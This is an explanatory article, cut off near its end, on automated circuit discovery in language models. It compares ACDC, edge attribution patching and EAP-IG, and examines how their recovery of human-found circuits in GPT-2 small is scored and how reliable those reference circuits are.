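# Edge attribution patching and ACDC: how methods for finding circuits in neural networks are validated

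## Circuits, patching and the two algorithms

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher picks one narrow task that a language model can do, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and looks for the small part of the model, called a circuit, that performs the task. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, disabling components one after another and tracing the effects back from the output, which is slow and hard to scale.

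Two methods from 2023 automate the search for circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which changes the connections inside the model one at a time and measures the effect on the output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those measurements with an estimate from a gradient, the vector of slopes also used to train neural networks. They called the method edge attribution patching (EAP) and reported that it recovered known circuits better than ACDC with much less computation. This result is strange because EAP only estimates the effects that ACDC measures. Explaining it depends on what each method computes and what counts as finding the right circuit.

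### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers study most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

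Each head and MLP takes the residual stream, a running total, as its input and adds its output to that total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into one number for each possible next token, called the token's logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, the input of any component splits into the contributions of everything before it, so the model can be drawn as a computational graph. The nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the input and the output, and an edge from node u to node v stands for the part of v's input that came from u. Every node has an edge to every node downstream of it. A head has three separate inputs: the query and key determine which positions it attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Researchers usually count a separate edge into each, so a head in the fourth layer, which has 40 nodes before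 it, has 120 incoming edges.

This comes to 32,491 edges for the whole of GPT-2 small, the figure in Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Conmy and colleagues have 32,923. The extra 432 edges are exactly three per head and presumably come from a difference in how edges are counted. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that ACDC's code counts some "direct computation" and "placeholder" edges that their own library leaves out, although the underlying graphs are equivalent.

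A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it as a small selection of nodes and edges that, on its own, keeps much of the whole model's performance on the task. They point out that this definition depends on how one draws the graph, selects edges and measures recovered performance. For example, a finer graph, with a node for every neuron or for every token position, could give a different circuit.

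### Clean and corrupted prompts

The standard example task is indirect object identification. Given the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". The corrupted prompt is a matched sentence without the cue that determines the answer. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes John and Mary about equally likely. Conmy and colleagues replace all the names with three new ones.

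The two prompts are kept so similar because a model does many things at once on any sentence, as Neel Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* (2023). It has to register that the text is English, that a name should come next, and that some names are more common than others. All of this happens in both runs, so they differ mostly in the part under study, which works out which name comes next.

To measure how well the model does the task, one needs a number, the task metric. Here it is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both names equally cancels out. The main alternative is the KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution P of the intact model with the distribution Q of the altered one:

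D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all possible next tokens x.

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, so it can be used for any next-token task.

In activation patching, one first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every node's output. One then runs it on the clean prompt, substitutes the stored value at one chosen place, and measures the change in the metric. To patch the edge from u to v, one replaces u's contribution to v's input and leaves its contributions to other nodes unchanged. Substituting a value from another prompt is one form of ablation, the general name for removing a component's information. Other researchers set the value to zero or to its average over a dataset. Conmy and colleagues prefer the corrupted prompt, citing the argument that zeros and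 averages can put a model into states far from any it reaches on real text.

Patching also gives a test of a finished circuit. One runs the model on clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit patched at once. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the input of each node v becomes

Σ [ i·z_u + (1 − i)·z′_u ], summed over the edges from earlier nodes u,

where i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other, z′_u is u's output on the corrupted prompt, and z_u is u's output on the present run. The second of these may differ from the ordinary clean value, since u's own input may already be partly corrupted. With every edge in the circuit this is the normal clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run.

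If behaviour on the task survives, the circuit is faithful. To put a number on it, let b be the full model's metric on clean prompts, b′ its metric on corrupted prompts, and m the circuit's metric. Then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

If a model's logit difference is 4 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 3 scores 0.75. The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some components push against the right answer, so a circuit without them can outperform the full model. The score also becomes erratic when b and b′ are close. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) reports a circuit that scored 2.15 on a multiple-choice question where b and b′ differed by only 0.12.

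### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues describe the manual work as three steps: choose a task with prompts and a metric, choose the graph's level of detail, then patch repeatedly to remove the parts not needed for the task. ACDC automates the third step. The user supplies clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold τ, and the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Start with the full graph, and order the nodes from output to input.
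2. At the current node, pick one incoming edge. Patch it, run the model on the clean prompts, and compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the result.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ compared with its value just before this edge was patched, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Go on to the next incoming edge, and when the node has none left, to the next node.

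ACDC removes an edge e whenever D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ, where G is the full model and H is the graph that remains at that point.

When ACDC removes an edge, that edge carries its corrupted value in every later test. The ten-thousandth test therefore measures what an edge contributes to a version of GPT-2 small in which thousands of other edges are already corrupted. An edge that the intact model could do without may have become essential by then, because the edge that could have substituted for it is already corrupted.

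The order of the tests therefore matters. Conmy and colleagues treat it as an adjustable setting. They normally go from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower, but a different order of heads gave better results on one of their tasks, continuing a repeated sequence. The threshold limits only the increase in divergence from each removal, so a thousand removals that each add just under 0.001 can bring the total to nearly 1. In practice, researchers try many values of τ and get a family of circuits. On the indirect object task, τ = 0.00398 left 443 of the 32,923 edges.

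ACDC can also use the logit difference as its metric, but Conmy and colleagues found the KL divergence the least flawed choice overall. In an early version that maximised the logit difference, the value varied between 1.5 and 5.0 within one run, while the human-found circuit scored 3.55. A subgraph that "overperforms" in this way can lose components that the model uses and still score well.

### Edge attribution patching

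The idea of replacing patches with gradients came from Nanda, who developed it while at Anthropic and called it attribution patching. Take one edge and write L(e) for the task metric when that edge carries the vector e and everything else is as in the clean run. Patching the edge changes the metric by L(e_corr) − L(e_clean). Close to a given point, a smooth function looks like its tangent, which is what the first-order Taylor expansion states:

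L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∇L(e_clean).

Subtracting L(e_clean) from both sides shows that the effect of the patch is roughly the change in the activation times the slope of the metric at the clean value.

As it stands, this seems to call for a separate gradient for each edge. It does not, because the receiving node's input is a sum. If u's contribution to v shifts by a small amount, v's input shifts by the same amount, whichever u it was. All edges into v therefore share one gradient, the gradient of L with respect to v's input, and the score of the edge from u to v is

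(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L.

One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every z′_u, and one on the clean prompt gives every z_u. One backward pass from the clean run, using the same routine that computes gradients in training, gives ∇_v L at every node's input. Each edge then requires one dot product, and a matrix multiplication can compute these in bulk.

Nanda had already described this edge-level formula under the name "direct attribution path patching", but in the reverse direction, patching clean values into the corrupted run and taking the gradient there. Nanda proposed it only as a quick way to generate hypotheses for slower methods to check. Syed and colleagues made it into a complete circuit-finding algorithm. They average each edge's score over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k. The absolute value matters because the model still uses an edge with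 a large positive score, meaning one whose corruption improves the metric, on the task.

EAP cannot use the KL divergence. On the clean run, with nothing patched, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero, the lowest value it can take. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero in every direction, so every edge would score zero. ACDC has no such trouble, since it makes the full change and looks at the result. EAP needs a task metric instead, and so needs someone to specify what the right and wrong answers are. (Averaging gradients over several points, as in the later variant EAP-IG, removes this restriction.)

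### Two examples by hand

Suppose two edges each carry one number, a and b, and the metric is L = 2a + min(b, 1). On the clean prompt a = 1 and b = 3, so L = 3. On the corrupted prompt a and b are both 0.

Patching a takes L from 3 to 1, a change of −2. The slope in a is 2 and the distance is −1, so the EAP score is also −2. Patching b takes L from 3 to 2, a change of −1. But the term min(b, 1) is flat at b = 3, so the slope there is 0 and the EAP score is −3 × 0 = 0. EAP therefore ranks b as irrelevant, even though b accounts for a third of the metric. The linear estimate uses only the slope at the clean value, so it misses any drop that begins further from that value.

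Now let L = min(a + b, 1), with a = b = 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Either edge is enough to hold L at 1, so patching only one changes nothing. The slope at a + b = 2 is zero, so EAP scores both edges 0, and this time the estimate exactly matches the effect of patching each edge alone. But patching both edges takes L to 0, which scores for single patches miss. As Wu and Barez stress for edges in general, the effects of single patches do not add up to the effect of patching the edges together.

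ACDC does better here, but it finds only one of the two edges the model uses. Suppose it works on L directly and removes an edge if L falls by less than a threshold τ, where τ < 1. Patching a leaves L unchanged, so ACDC removes a. It then patches b with a still corrupted, and L falls from 1 to 0, so b stays. The resulting circuit does the task, but which edge it contains depends on the order of the tests.

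Conmy and colleagues built this case as a one-layer transformer in which an MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the outputs of two attention heads. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so this equals min(x + y, 1). ACDC recovered one of the heads, while HISP, an older gradient-based method, recovered neither.

Reversing the direction of the patches changes which circuits the method misses. If we start from the corrupted run, where a = b = 0 and L = 0, and restore a alone, L rises to 1. The slope at the starting point is also 1, so both edges get the full score. But if a circuit needs both inputs at once, such as L = max(a + b − 1, 0), restoring either alone leaves L at 0, and both edges score zero. Starting from the clean run and corrupting either input would have detected both. The first kind of redundancy, where either input is enough, does occur in real models. Nanda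 notes that in GPT-2 small, disabling a head that normally supplies the name makes some later heads contribute more to the answer.

These examples also make the 2023 result somewhat less surprising. EAP approximates the effect of patching each edge on its own in an otherwise intact model, whereas ACDC measures the effect of each edge given all the removals so far, normally with a different metric. A ranking by EAP could therefore in principle come closer to a known circuit than ACDC does, even if it doesn't accurately estimate anything ACDC computes.

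### What each method costs

ACDC needs at most about one forward pass over the prompts per edge, or roughly 32,000 passes for GPT-2 small. It can need fewer because once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, its incoming edges can't affect the output, so a program can drop them without testing them. Conmy and colleagues report a run that took 8 minutes on one NVIDIA A100 GPU with 50 prompts, but it used a coarser graph that does not separate query, key and value (11,611 edges by the counting above). Larger experiments, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, sometimes took several hours.

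EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges. For a similar task, patching each of the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times. Direct patching takes 120,000 forward passes, while the gradient estimate takes about as much compute as four, since a backward pass needs roughly twice as much as a forward pass.

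In the 2023 version of the EAP paper, Syed and colleagues wrote that the number of forward passes ACDC requires grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This overstates how fast the gap grows with model size. ACDC runs one test per edge, and a graph with n nodes has at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs to connect. Counting three inputs per head at most triples that number, so the growth is quadratic at worst. If the number of passes doubled with each node, GPT-2 small, with its 158 nodes, would need some 10^47 passes, and nobody could have run ACDC on it. The proceedings version, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), omits the sentence.

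Quadratic growth in the number of edges is still a problem for larger models. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model by present standards, has 386,713 edges by Wu and Barez's count. That is twelve times as many as GPT-2 small, with a little over three times the nodes, and each pass also takes more compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) write in *AtP* that even patching whole nodes, where the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of components, can take a prohibitive amount of compute for the largest models. ACDC is still used on small models, where the compute is manageable. In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

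## Recovering circuits that people had already found

Both 2023 papers tested their algorithms on tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. If an algorithm finds the same connections without using that work, it has presumably found the same mechanism. Conmy and colleagues set up this test, and Syed and colleagues reused it for three tasks. The first is indirect object identification (IOI), the task with John and Mary, in GPT-2 small. In Greater-Than, the same model should complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. In Docstring, a four-layer transformer without MLPs predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

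### Scoring a circuit against a reference

The human-found circuit serves as the answer key, or reference circuit. Every edge of the model's graph is either in it or not, so circuit discovery becomes a classification problem. Two rates describe how well a method does:

true positive rate (TPR) = reference edges kept / all reference edges

false positive rate (FPR) = other edges kept / all other edges

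Both rates rise from near 0 to 1 as the threshold is loosened from keeping almost no edges to keeping all of them. Plotting TPR against FPR for many thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number. A perfect method scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. For a method that ranks edges, such as EAP, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the reference circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it.

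ACDC does not rank edges, and its circuits for different values of τ may not be nested. Conmy and colleagues therefore plot one point per run, keep the points that no other run beats on both rates, and join them with steps, the most pessimistic way to fill the gaps. Wide gaps between thresholds thus lower ACDC's AUC somewhat. Methods that rank edges avoid this problem because a ranking gives a point for every possible circuit size.

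A method can have an AUC near 1 and still select many wrong edges, because the reference circuits are small relative to the whole model. The reference IOI circuit has 1,041 of GPT-2 small's 32,923 edges. A circuit with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05 would be close to the ideal corner of the plot, yet it would contain about 830 reference edges and 1,600 edges outside the reference circuit.

ACDC can also find a good circuit even when its AUC is low. In one Greater-Than run it selected 68 edges, all of which the earlier researchers had found. That run used the probability difference as its metric, which is the total probability of years above the starting year minus that of the rest. Over the whole range of thresholds, ACDC with this metric has an AUC of only 0.461, worse than chance. Most of the points on these curves come from runs that kept more than a tenth of all edges, and Conmy and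 colleagues don't expect such large circuits to matter much in practice.

### EAP, ACDC and two older methods

Syed and colleagues found that EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, while ACDC with the KL divergence beat it on Docstring. EAP was ahead on average across the tasks. They published the comparison as plotted curves, not as a table of AUCs. In the 2024 proceedings version, they dropped a sentence concluding that EAP "outperforms all previous methods for circuit discovery", but nearly the same claim remains in the abstract.

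Conmy and colleagues do give a table, which covers ACDC and two older methods that they adapted for the purpose. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns a mask over the model's components by gradient descent, trading performance against the number of components kept. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) keeps the k components with the highest scores, where the score of a component C is the average over prompts of

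| (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x) |.

Here x and x′ are the clean and corrupted prompts, and F is the metric. Conmy and colleagues point out that this is attribution patching applied to nodes, except for the absolute value.

| Metric | Task | ACDC | HISP | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| KL divergence | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| KL divergence | IOI | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
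| Task metric | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |
| Task metric | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| Task metric | IOI | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |

With the KL divergence, ACDC is best on every task, but with the task metric it comes last on both GPT-2 tasks, far behind HISP. So HISP, which uses a gradient estimate, had already outscored ACDC's direct interventions in the ACDC paper itself, even though the comparison put HISP at a disadvantage. HISP selects nodes, and Conmy and colleagues turned its selection into a circuit by including every edge between two selected nodes. Miller and colleagues note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that this can make it impossible to order the edges correctly, since an unimportant edge may connect two important nodes.

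The HISP figures may not all be reliable, though. Under the task metric, they are identical to three decimals whether Conmy and colleagues substituted corrupted activations or zeros. The formulas for the two substitutions differ, so one of the settings may not have taken effect.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later reported AUC values for EAP in *PAHQ*, where they reran the comparison while testing a faster, low-precision version of ACDC. With the task metric, EAP scored 0.70 on IOI, 0.89 on Greater-Than and 0.83 on Docstring, against 0.97, 0.87 and 0.94 for ACDC. EAP keeps a narrow lead on Greater-Than but scores far below ACDC on IOI, where it led in 2023. This result is hard to interpret because the ACDC score of 0.97 on IOI is far above the 0.589 in the table, although Wang and colleagues report using the same model and thresholds. They also list scores for EAP with the KL divergence,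 although that combination should give every edge a score of zero. The rerun doesn't overturn the 2023 result, but it suggests that the order on IOI depends on implementation details.

Syed and colleagues also combined the two methods on Docstring, running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept. ACDC could only remove edges from this set, so the combination helps if most of the edges it removes are not in the known circuit. The combined circuits improved on EAP's ROC curve, and Syed and colleagues recommend this order for future work. It takes little compute, since ACDC has far fewer edges to test. However, the evidence for the combination is weak. Varying the two methods' thresholds produces a grid of circuits, and picking the best requires already knowing the correct circuit. ACDC alone had also already beaten EAP on Docstring, so comparing the combination with ACDC alone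 would have been more informative.

### Why EAP came out ahead

On Docstring, EAP's scores correlate only weakly with the measured effects of patching, so accurate estimates of those effects don't explain its better results. EAP and ACDC also find different edges. On a different task, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between an EAP circuit and an ACDC circuit as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap was 0.59 in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.25 in one with 1.4 billion.

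EAP gives edges in the reference circuit scores further from zero than it gives other edges. On IOI, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.140 for reference edges and 0.008 for the rest, a ratio of 17. The ratio is 12 on Greater-Than and just under 4 on Docstring, the task where EAP did worse than ACDC.

ACDC with the task metric is a weak baseline on the two GPT-2 tasks, where HISP and SP also beat it. This is probably partly because a search can over-optimise the metric. Some IOI circuits that Conmy and colleagues found this way had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. EAP avoids this problem because it scores every edge in the intact model. The over-optimisation is well documented, but its role in ACDC's low AUCs is inferred. It also can't explain why EAP beat ACDC with the KL divergence, which doesn't reward such large logit differences.

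The two methods also treat edges that hurt performance on the task differently. The IOI circuit includes two "negative name movers", heads that make the right name less likely. Corrupting an edge from one of them raises the logit difference, so ACDC removes the edge at any threshold when it uses logit difference as its metric. Conmy and colleagues confirm that ACDC never finds these heads with that metric, and finds them only at very small thresholds with the KL divergence. EAP ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, which puts edges from these heads near the top. In the proceedings version, edges from negative name movers have an average score of +0.31, compared with −0.09 for edges from the ordinary name movers, which supply the right name.

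This difference probably accounts for little of the gap, because it involves only two of the 26 heads and the AUC weights every reference edge equally. Conmy and colleagues also tried a rule in ACDC that keeps an edge if removing it changes the logit difference by a large amount in either direction. On IOI, this absolute-value rule did even worse than the signed rule.

Syed and colleagues mention that human-found circuits are imperfect, which adds noise to the measurement. Random noise would pull every method's score towards 0.5, so errors in these circuits would favour EAP only if they were biased. The errors in the IOI circuit may well be, because Conmy and colleagues built its list of edges by connecting whole groups of heads to one another. ACDC drops edges that others between the same groups can replace, and each dropped edge counts as a miss. EAP may keep more of these edges.

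ACDC may have found the right heads but only some of the edges between them. This is conjecture, but the ACDC paper offers some support. When Conmy and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges, ACDC with the task metric beat HISP on IOI (0.777 to 0.728) and on Greater-Than (0.766 to 0.631).

Testing on models whose circuits are already known avoids the problem of an incorrect reference circuit. For *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta and colleagues trained small transformers to carry out given programs, so the correct circuit is known from the start. ACDC had a higher AUC than EAP on these models, with an effect size of 0.91, meaning that a randomly drawn ACDC score would be higher than a randomly drawn EAP score about 91% of the time. This reversal is consistent with the idea that EAP's lead in 2023 was partly due to the reference circuits, though the InterpBench models also differ from GPT-2 in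 many other ways.

On Docstring, Syed and colleagues also ranked edges by the measured effect of patching each one alone in the intact model, a control that could separate some of these explanations. If this ranking and EAP have similar AUCs, errors in the gradient estimate do little harm. If the ranking beats ACDC with the same metric, the problem is ACDC's step-by-step removal of edges. But EAP did worse on Docstring than ACDC with the KL divergence, so the control can't explain EAP's better results on IOI and Greater-Than. Syed and colleagues thought the control would take too much compute on GPT-2 small. It looks feasible, though, because a full ranking takes one forward pass per edge, roughly as much compute as one ACDC run at a very low threshold, and ACDC needs a separate run for every threshold on its curve.

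### The three reference circuits

The researchers who found these circuits mostly described groups of attention heads and the flow of information between them, so Conmy and colleagues had to turn the descriptions into lists of edges. They then tested each list as a circuit by corrupting every edge that wasn't on it.

| Task | Edges in the reference | Metric | Reference circuit | Full model | KL divergence from full model |
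|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | Logit difference | 3.24 | 4.11 | 0.44 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | Probability difference | 72% | 84% | 0.078 |
| Docstring | 37 | Logit difference | −1.6 | 0.48 | 1.1 |

For IOI, the original diagram groups 26 heads by role. To convert it into edges, Conmy and colleagues connected each member of a group to each member of the next, then added all connections between these heads and the MLPs, the input and the output. The original analysis covered only heads and tested the circuit by ablating nodes. Many of the 1,041 edges therefore come from the conversion, and no one had shown that each one matters.

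Greater-Than required a more arbitrary choice. In the published circuit, the queries of some middle-layer heads receive input from all earlier layers. Those edges would have made up more than half of the reference, so Conmy and colleagues "compromised" and kept only the ones from early MLPs. The published circuit still performs reasonably well. O'Neill and Bui's *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) scored it on 100 new prompts and got a probability difference of 71.3%, against 77.0% for the full model. Their own method selected 29 heads instead of 9 and reached 76.5%. Measured against the published circuit, at least 20 of those 29 heads are false positives, even though the larger circuit matches the model more closely.

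The Docstring reference circuit fails at the task. Its logit difference of −1.6 means that, on average, it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. Heimersheim and Janiak, who found the circuit, had suggested which edges were important but lacked the software to test them. They had tested heads by restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, so the failure is stronger evidence against their list of edges than against their account of what the heads do.

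In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested all three reference circuits with slightly different edge counts. They measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer or, for Greater-Than, any correct year. The IOI circuit scored 99% and the Greater-Than circuit 99.7%, but the Docstring circuit scored only 34%. ACDC circuits of the same size, 24 edges, averaged 36% on Docstring. Twenty-four edges are probably too few for this task under this kind of ablation, whether people or ACDC select them.

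This makes ACDC's high AUC on Docstring seem less impressive. At one threshold, ACDC returned 34 edges that closely match the reference, with a logit difference of −1.7. At a lower threshold, it returned 258 edges, with a logit difference of 0.58, slightly above the full model's. The reference has only 37 edges, so at least 221 of the 258 are false positives when judged against it. The reference is also not entirely independent of the algorithms. Heimersheim and Janiak's circuit contained two first-layer heads that Conmy and colleagues left out as irrelevant to these prompts. According to O'Neill and Bui, Conmy and colleagues decided this after running ACDC, HISP and SP and inspecting the heads by hand.

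Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the human-found circuits probably include extraneous edges and miss more important ones, and that this limits what one can conclude from the AUCs. Syed and colleagues add that the test can't be run on any task that people don't yet understand.

### The case for the test

Despite these faults, comparison with a human-found circuit can catch errors that a performance score misses. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem to recover the model's full performance. A reference circuit that lists harmful components, such as the negative name movers, would show that they are missing.

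The IOI circuit is especially useful for this because its discoverers worked out a role for each head. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit with six discovery algorithms, includes IOI to check that the algorithms find the right components "and not merely a high-scoring subgraph". Atkinson and Prakash call ACDC's results relatively poor in their seminar notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2024). Atkinson thinks the ACDC paper's lasting contribution was the idea of automating circuit discovery and judging the algorithms against known circuits.

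Agreement between the algorithms' circuits and the reference circuits is stronger evidence if the two were found independently. The algorithms did not use the reference circuits as input, so a close match is very unlikely to be chance. But the people who found the reference circuits also relied on patching, so both sets of circuits could lack a mechanism that patching tends to miss. The research groups also overlap, since Conmy is an author of the original IOI paper and of both algorithm papers, and Heimersheim worked on both the Docstring circuit and ACDC. For real transformers, there is no obvious better reference. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits.

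Researchers still use this test, though often on nodes rather than edges. *IBCircuit* (2026) gives ROC curves for nodes on IOI and Greater-Than, and *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports the share of the IOI circuit's nodes that each method recovers. *CircuitKIT* also compares heads. Comparing nodes seems the better use of the IOI circuit, because the researchers who found it tested the heads directly, while many of the edges in the 2023 comparison came from Conmy and colleagues' rule for joining groups.

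## Errors in the gradient estimate and their repair

EAP recovered known circuits well in 2023 even though it estimated the effects of individual edges poorly. Syed and colleagues checked the estimates on Docstring, where the model is small enough to patch every edge directly. When they regressed the measured effects on the EAP scores, the slope was 0.531 and the scores explained only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27).

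The low slope of 0.531 reflects the weak correlation between EAP scores and measured effects, although Syed and colleagues took it to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. In a regression with one predictor, the slope is the correlation r multiplied by the ratio of the outcome's standard deviation to the predictor's. Here r = √0.27 ≈ 0.52, and 0.531 / 0.52 ≈ 1.02, so the EAP scores and the measured effects have almost the same spread. If EAP simply doubled every effect, its scores would have twice the spread and r would be 1. Predicting EAP scores from measured effects instead would give a slope of 0.27 / 0.531 ≈ 0.51, and the same reasoning would then imply that EAP halves effects. Because the correlation is weak, no single correction factor would fix the scores.

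The worst outliers that Syed and colleagues examined were edges from the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. As they moved the value on such an edge gradually from clean to corrupted, the logit difference followed a concave curve, which lies below its tangent at the clean end. In their main example, corrupting the edge raises the logit difference slightly, and EAP predicts too large a rise. When the metric falls along a concave curve, EAP underestimates the drop, as in the earlier example of min(b, 1).

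### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points instead of using only the clean one. They borrowed the idea from integrated gradients, an older method for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Let x and x′ be the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The score of the edge from u to v is

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ), summed over k = 1, …, m.

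The model runs on m blends of the two prompts, and the last blend is the clean prompt. With m = 1, the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP, but the number of passes still doesn't depend on the number of edges.

EAP-IG also makes the KL divergence usable. The gradient of the divergence is still zero at the clean prompt, but it is generally nonzero at the other four inputs because the model's predictions there differ from its clean ones.

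In the min(b, 1) example, b is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the five points are b = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so it averages 0.2. The EAP-IG score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6, which is closer to the true effect of −1 than EAP's score of 0. With more steps, the score would approach −1.

However, only one value changes in this example. In a real model, blending the prompts shifts every activation at once, so EAP-IG doesn't converge to the effect of patching one edge, even with more steps. In the earlier example L = min(a + b, 1), a and b both go from 1 to 0. At the five points a + b is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so the slope is 1 at two of them and each edge scores −0.4. With more steps, each score would approach −0.5. Patching either edge alone has no effect, so EAP's score of 0 was correct and EAP-IG's is wrong. But the two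 scores of −0.5 add up to −1, which is the effect of patching both edges. EAP-IG can therefore detect redundant edges that would be missed even by measuring the effect of each single patch exactly.

### Results on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Activation patching here scores each edge by its measured effect in the intact model, the effect that EAP estimates. They judged the circuits by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit keeps.

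They also changed how edges are selected. Taking the k highest-scoring edges often leaves nodes in the circuit with no incoming or no outgoing edges, and such nodes contribute nothing. Their greedy procedure starts at the output and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. Every selected node then has a path to the output, though some may still lack inputs.

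The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, Gender-Bias (continuing "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he"), Capital-Country, subject-verb agreement, and Hypernymy (continuing "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems").

| Task | EAP and EAP-IG | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Both level off near 0.6 | Quickly passes 0.8 with the logit difference |
| Gender-Bias | Both pass 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
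| Greater-Than | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher in small circuits | No clear lead |
| Capital-Country | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at every size | No clear lead |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP fails until 1,000 edges | Avoids EAP's failure |
| Hypernymy | EAP-IG far ahead of EAP | Behind EAP-IG with KL |

EAP fails on subject-verb agreement partly because it doesn't give a high score to the edge from the input to MLP 0, the MLP in the first layer. This edge is essential for the task, and all the other methods give it a high score. It starts at the embeddings, as did the worst outliers on Docstring. EAP's circuits also contain many heads without inputs. When Hanna and colleagues removed the disconnected parts, nothing remained of its circuits with 100 and 200 edges.

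On Hypernymy, EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, about 6% of the graph, while EAP was only halfway there. Activation patching also fell short of full faithfulness at that size, so removing all error from the estimates would not have been enough to reach it. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may score well partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. In two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG also did better than EAP wherever the two differed visibly. Neither was compared with activation patching in these models, because finding those circuits would have taken too much compute.

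EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP, although its errors are not consistently smaller. Its average error is usually slightly lower, but the difference is tiny compared with the errors themselves. Over the full list of edges, its ranking agrees less well with activation patching than EAP's does. However, its scores correlate better with the measured effects, above 0.8 on every task, and its top edges, up to about the first 50, agree better with those found by activation patching. Most edges barely matter for the task, so the order at the top is more important than the order of the other 32,000. The redundant edges in the example above may be another reason for the better circuits, though Hanna and colleagues did not test this.

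Any number of steps from three to 50 worked about equally well, but two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on Greater-Than. Averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, with no blends of the two, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. In the min(b, 1) example, this average gives −1.5, which overshoots the true effect but still shows that the edge matters. Much of the gain over EAP thus seems to come from including the gradient on the corrupted prompt.

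### More accurate estimates of single effects

Other researchers have tried to make the estimate match activation patching results more closely. Most of this work scores nodes, such as heads or neurons, so its results don't directly apply to ranking edges.

Kramár and colleagues made an early attempt to repair the estimate with AtP*, which corrects two failures that make attribution patching overlook important components. One occurs when a patch moves an activation into a region where the model responds differently, and the other when effects of opposite sign cancel. Kramár and colleagues also show how to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

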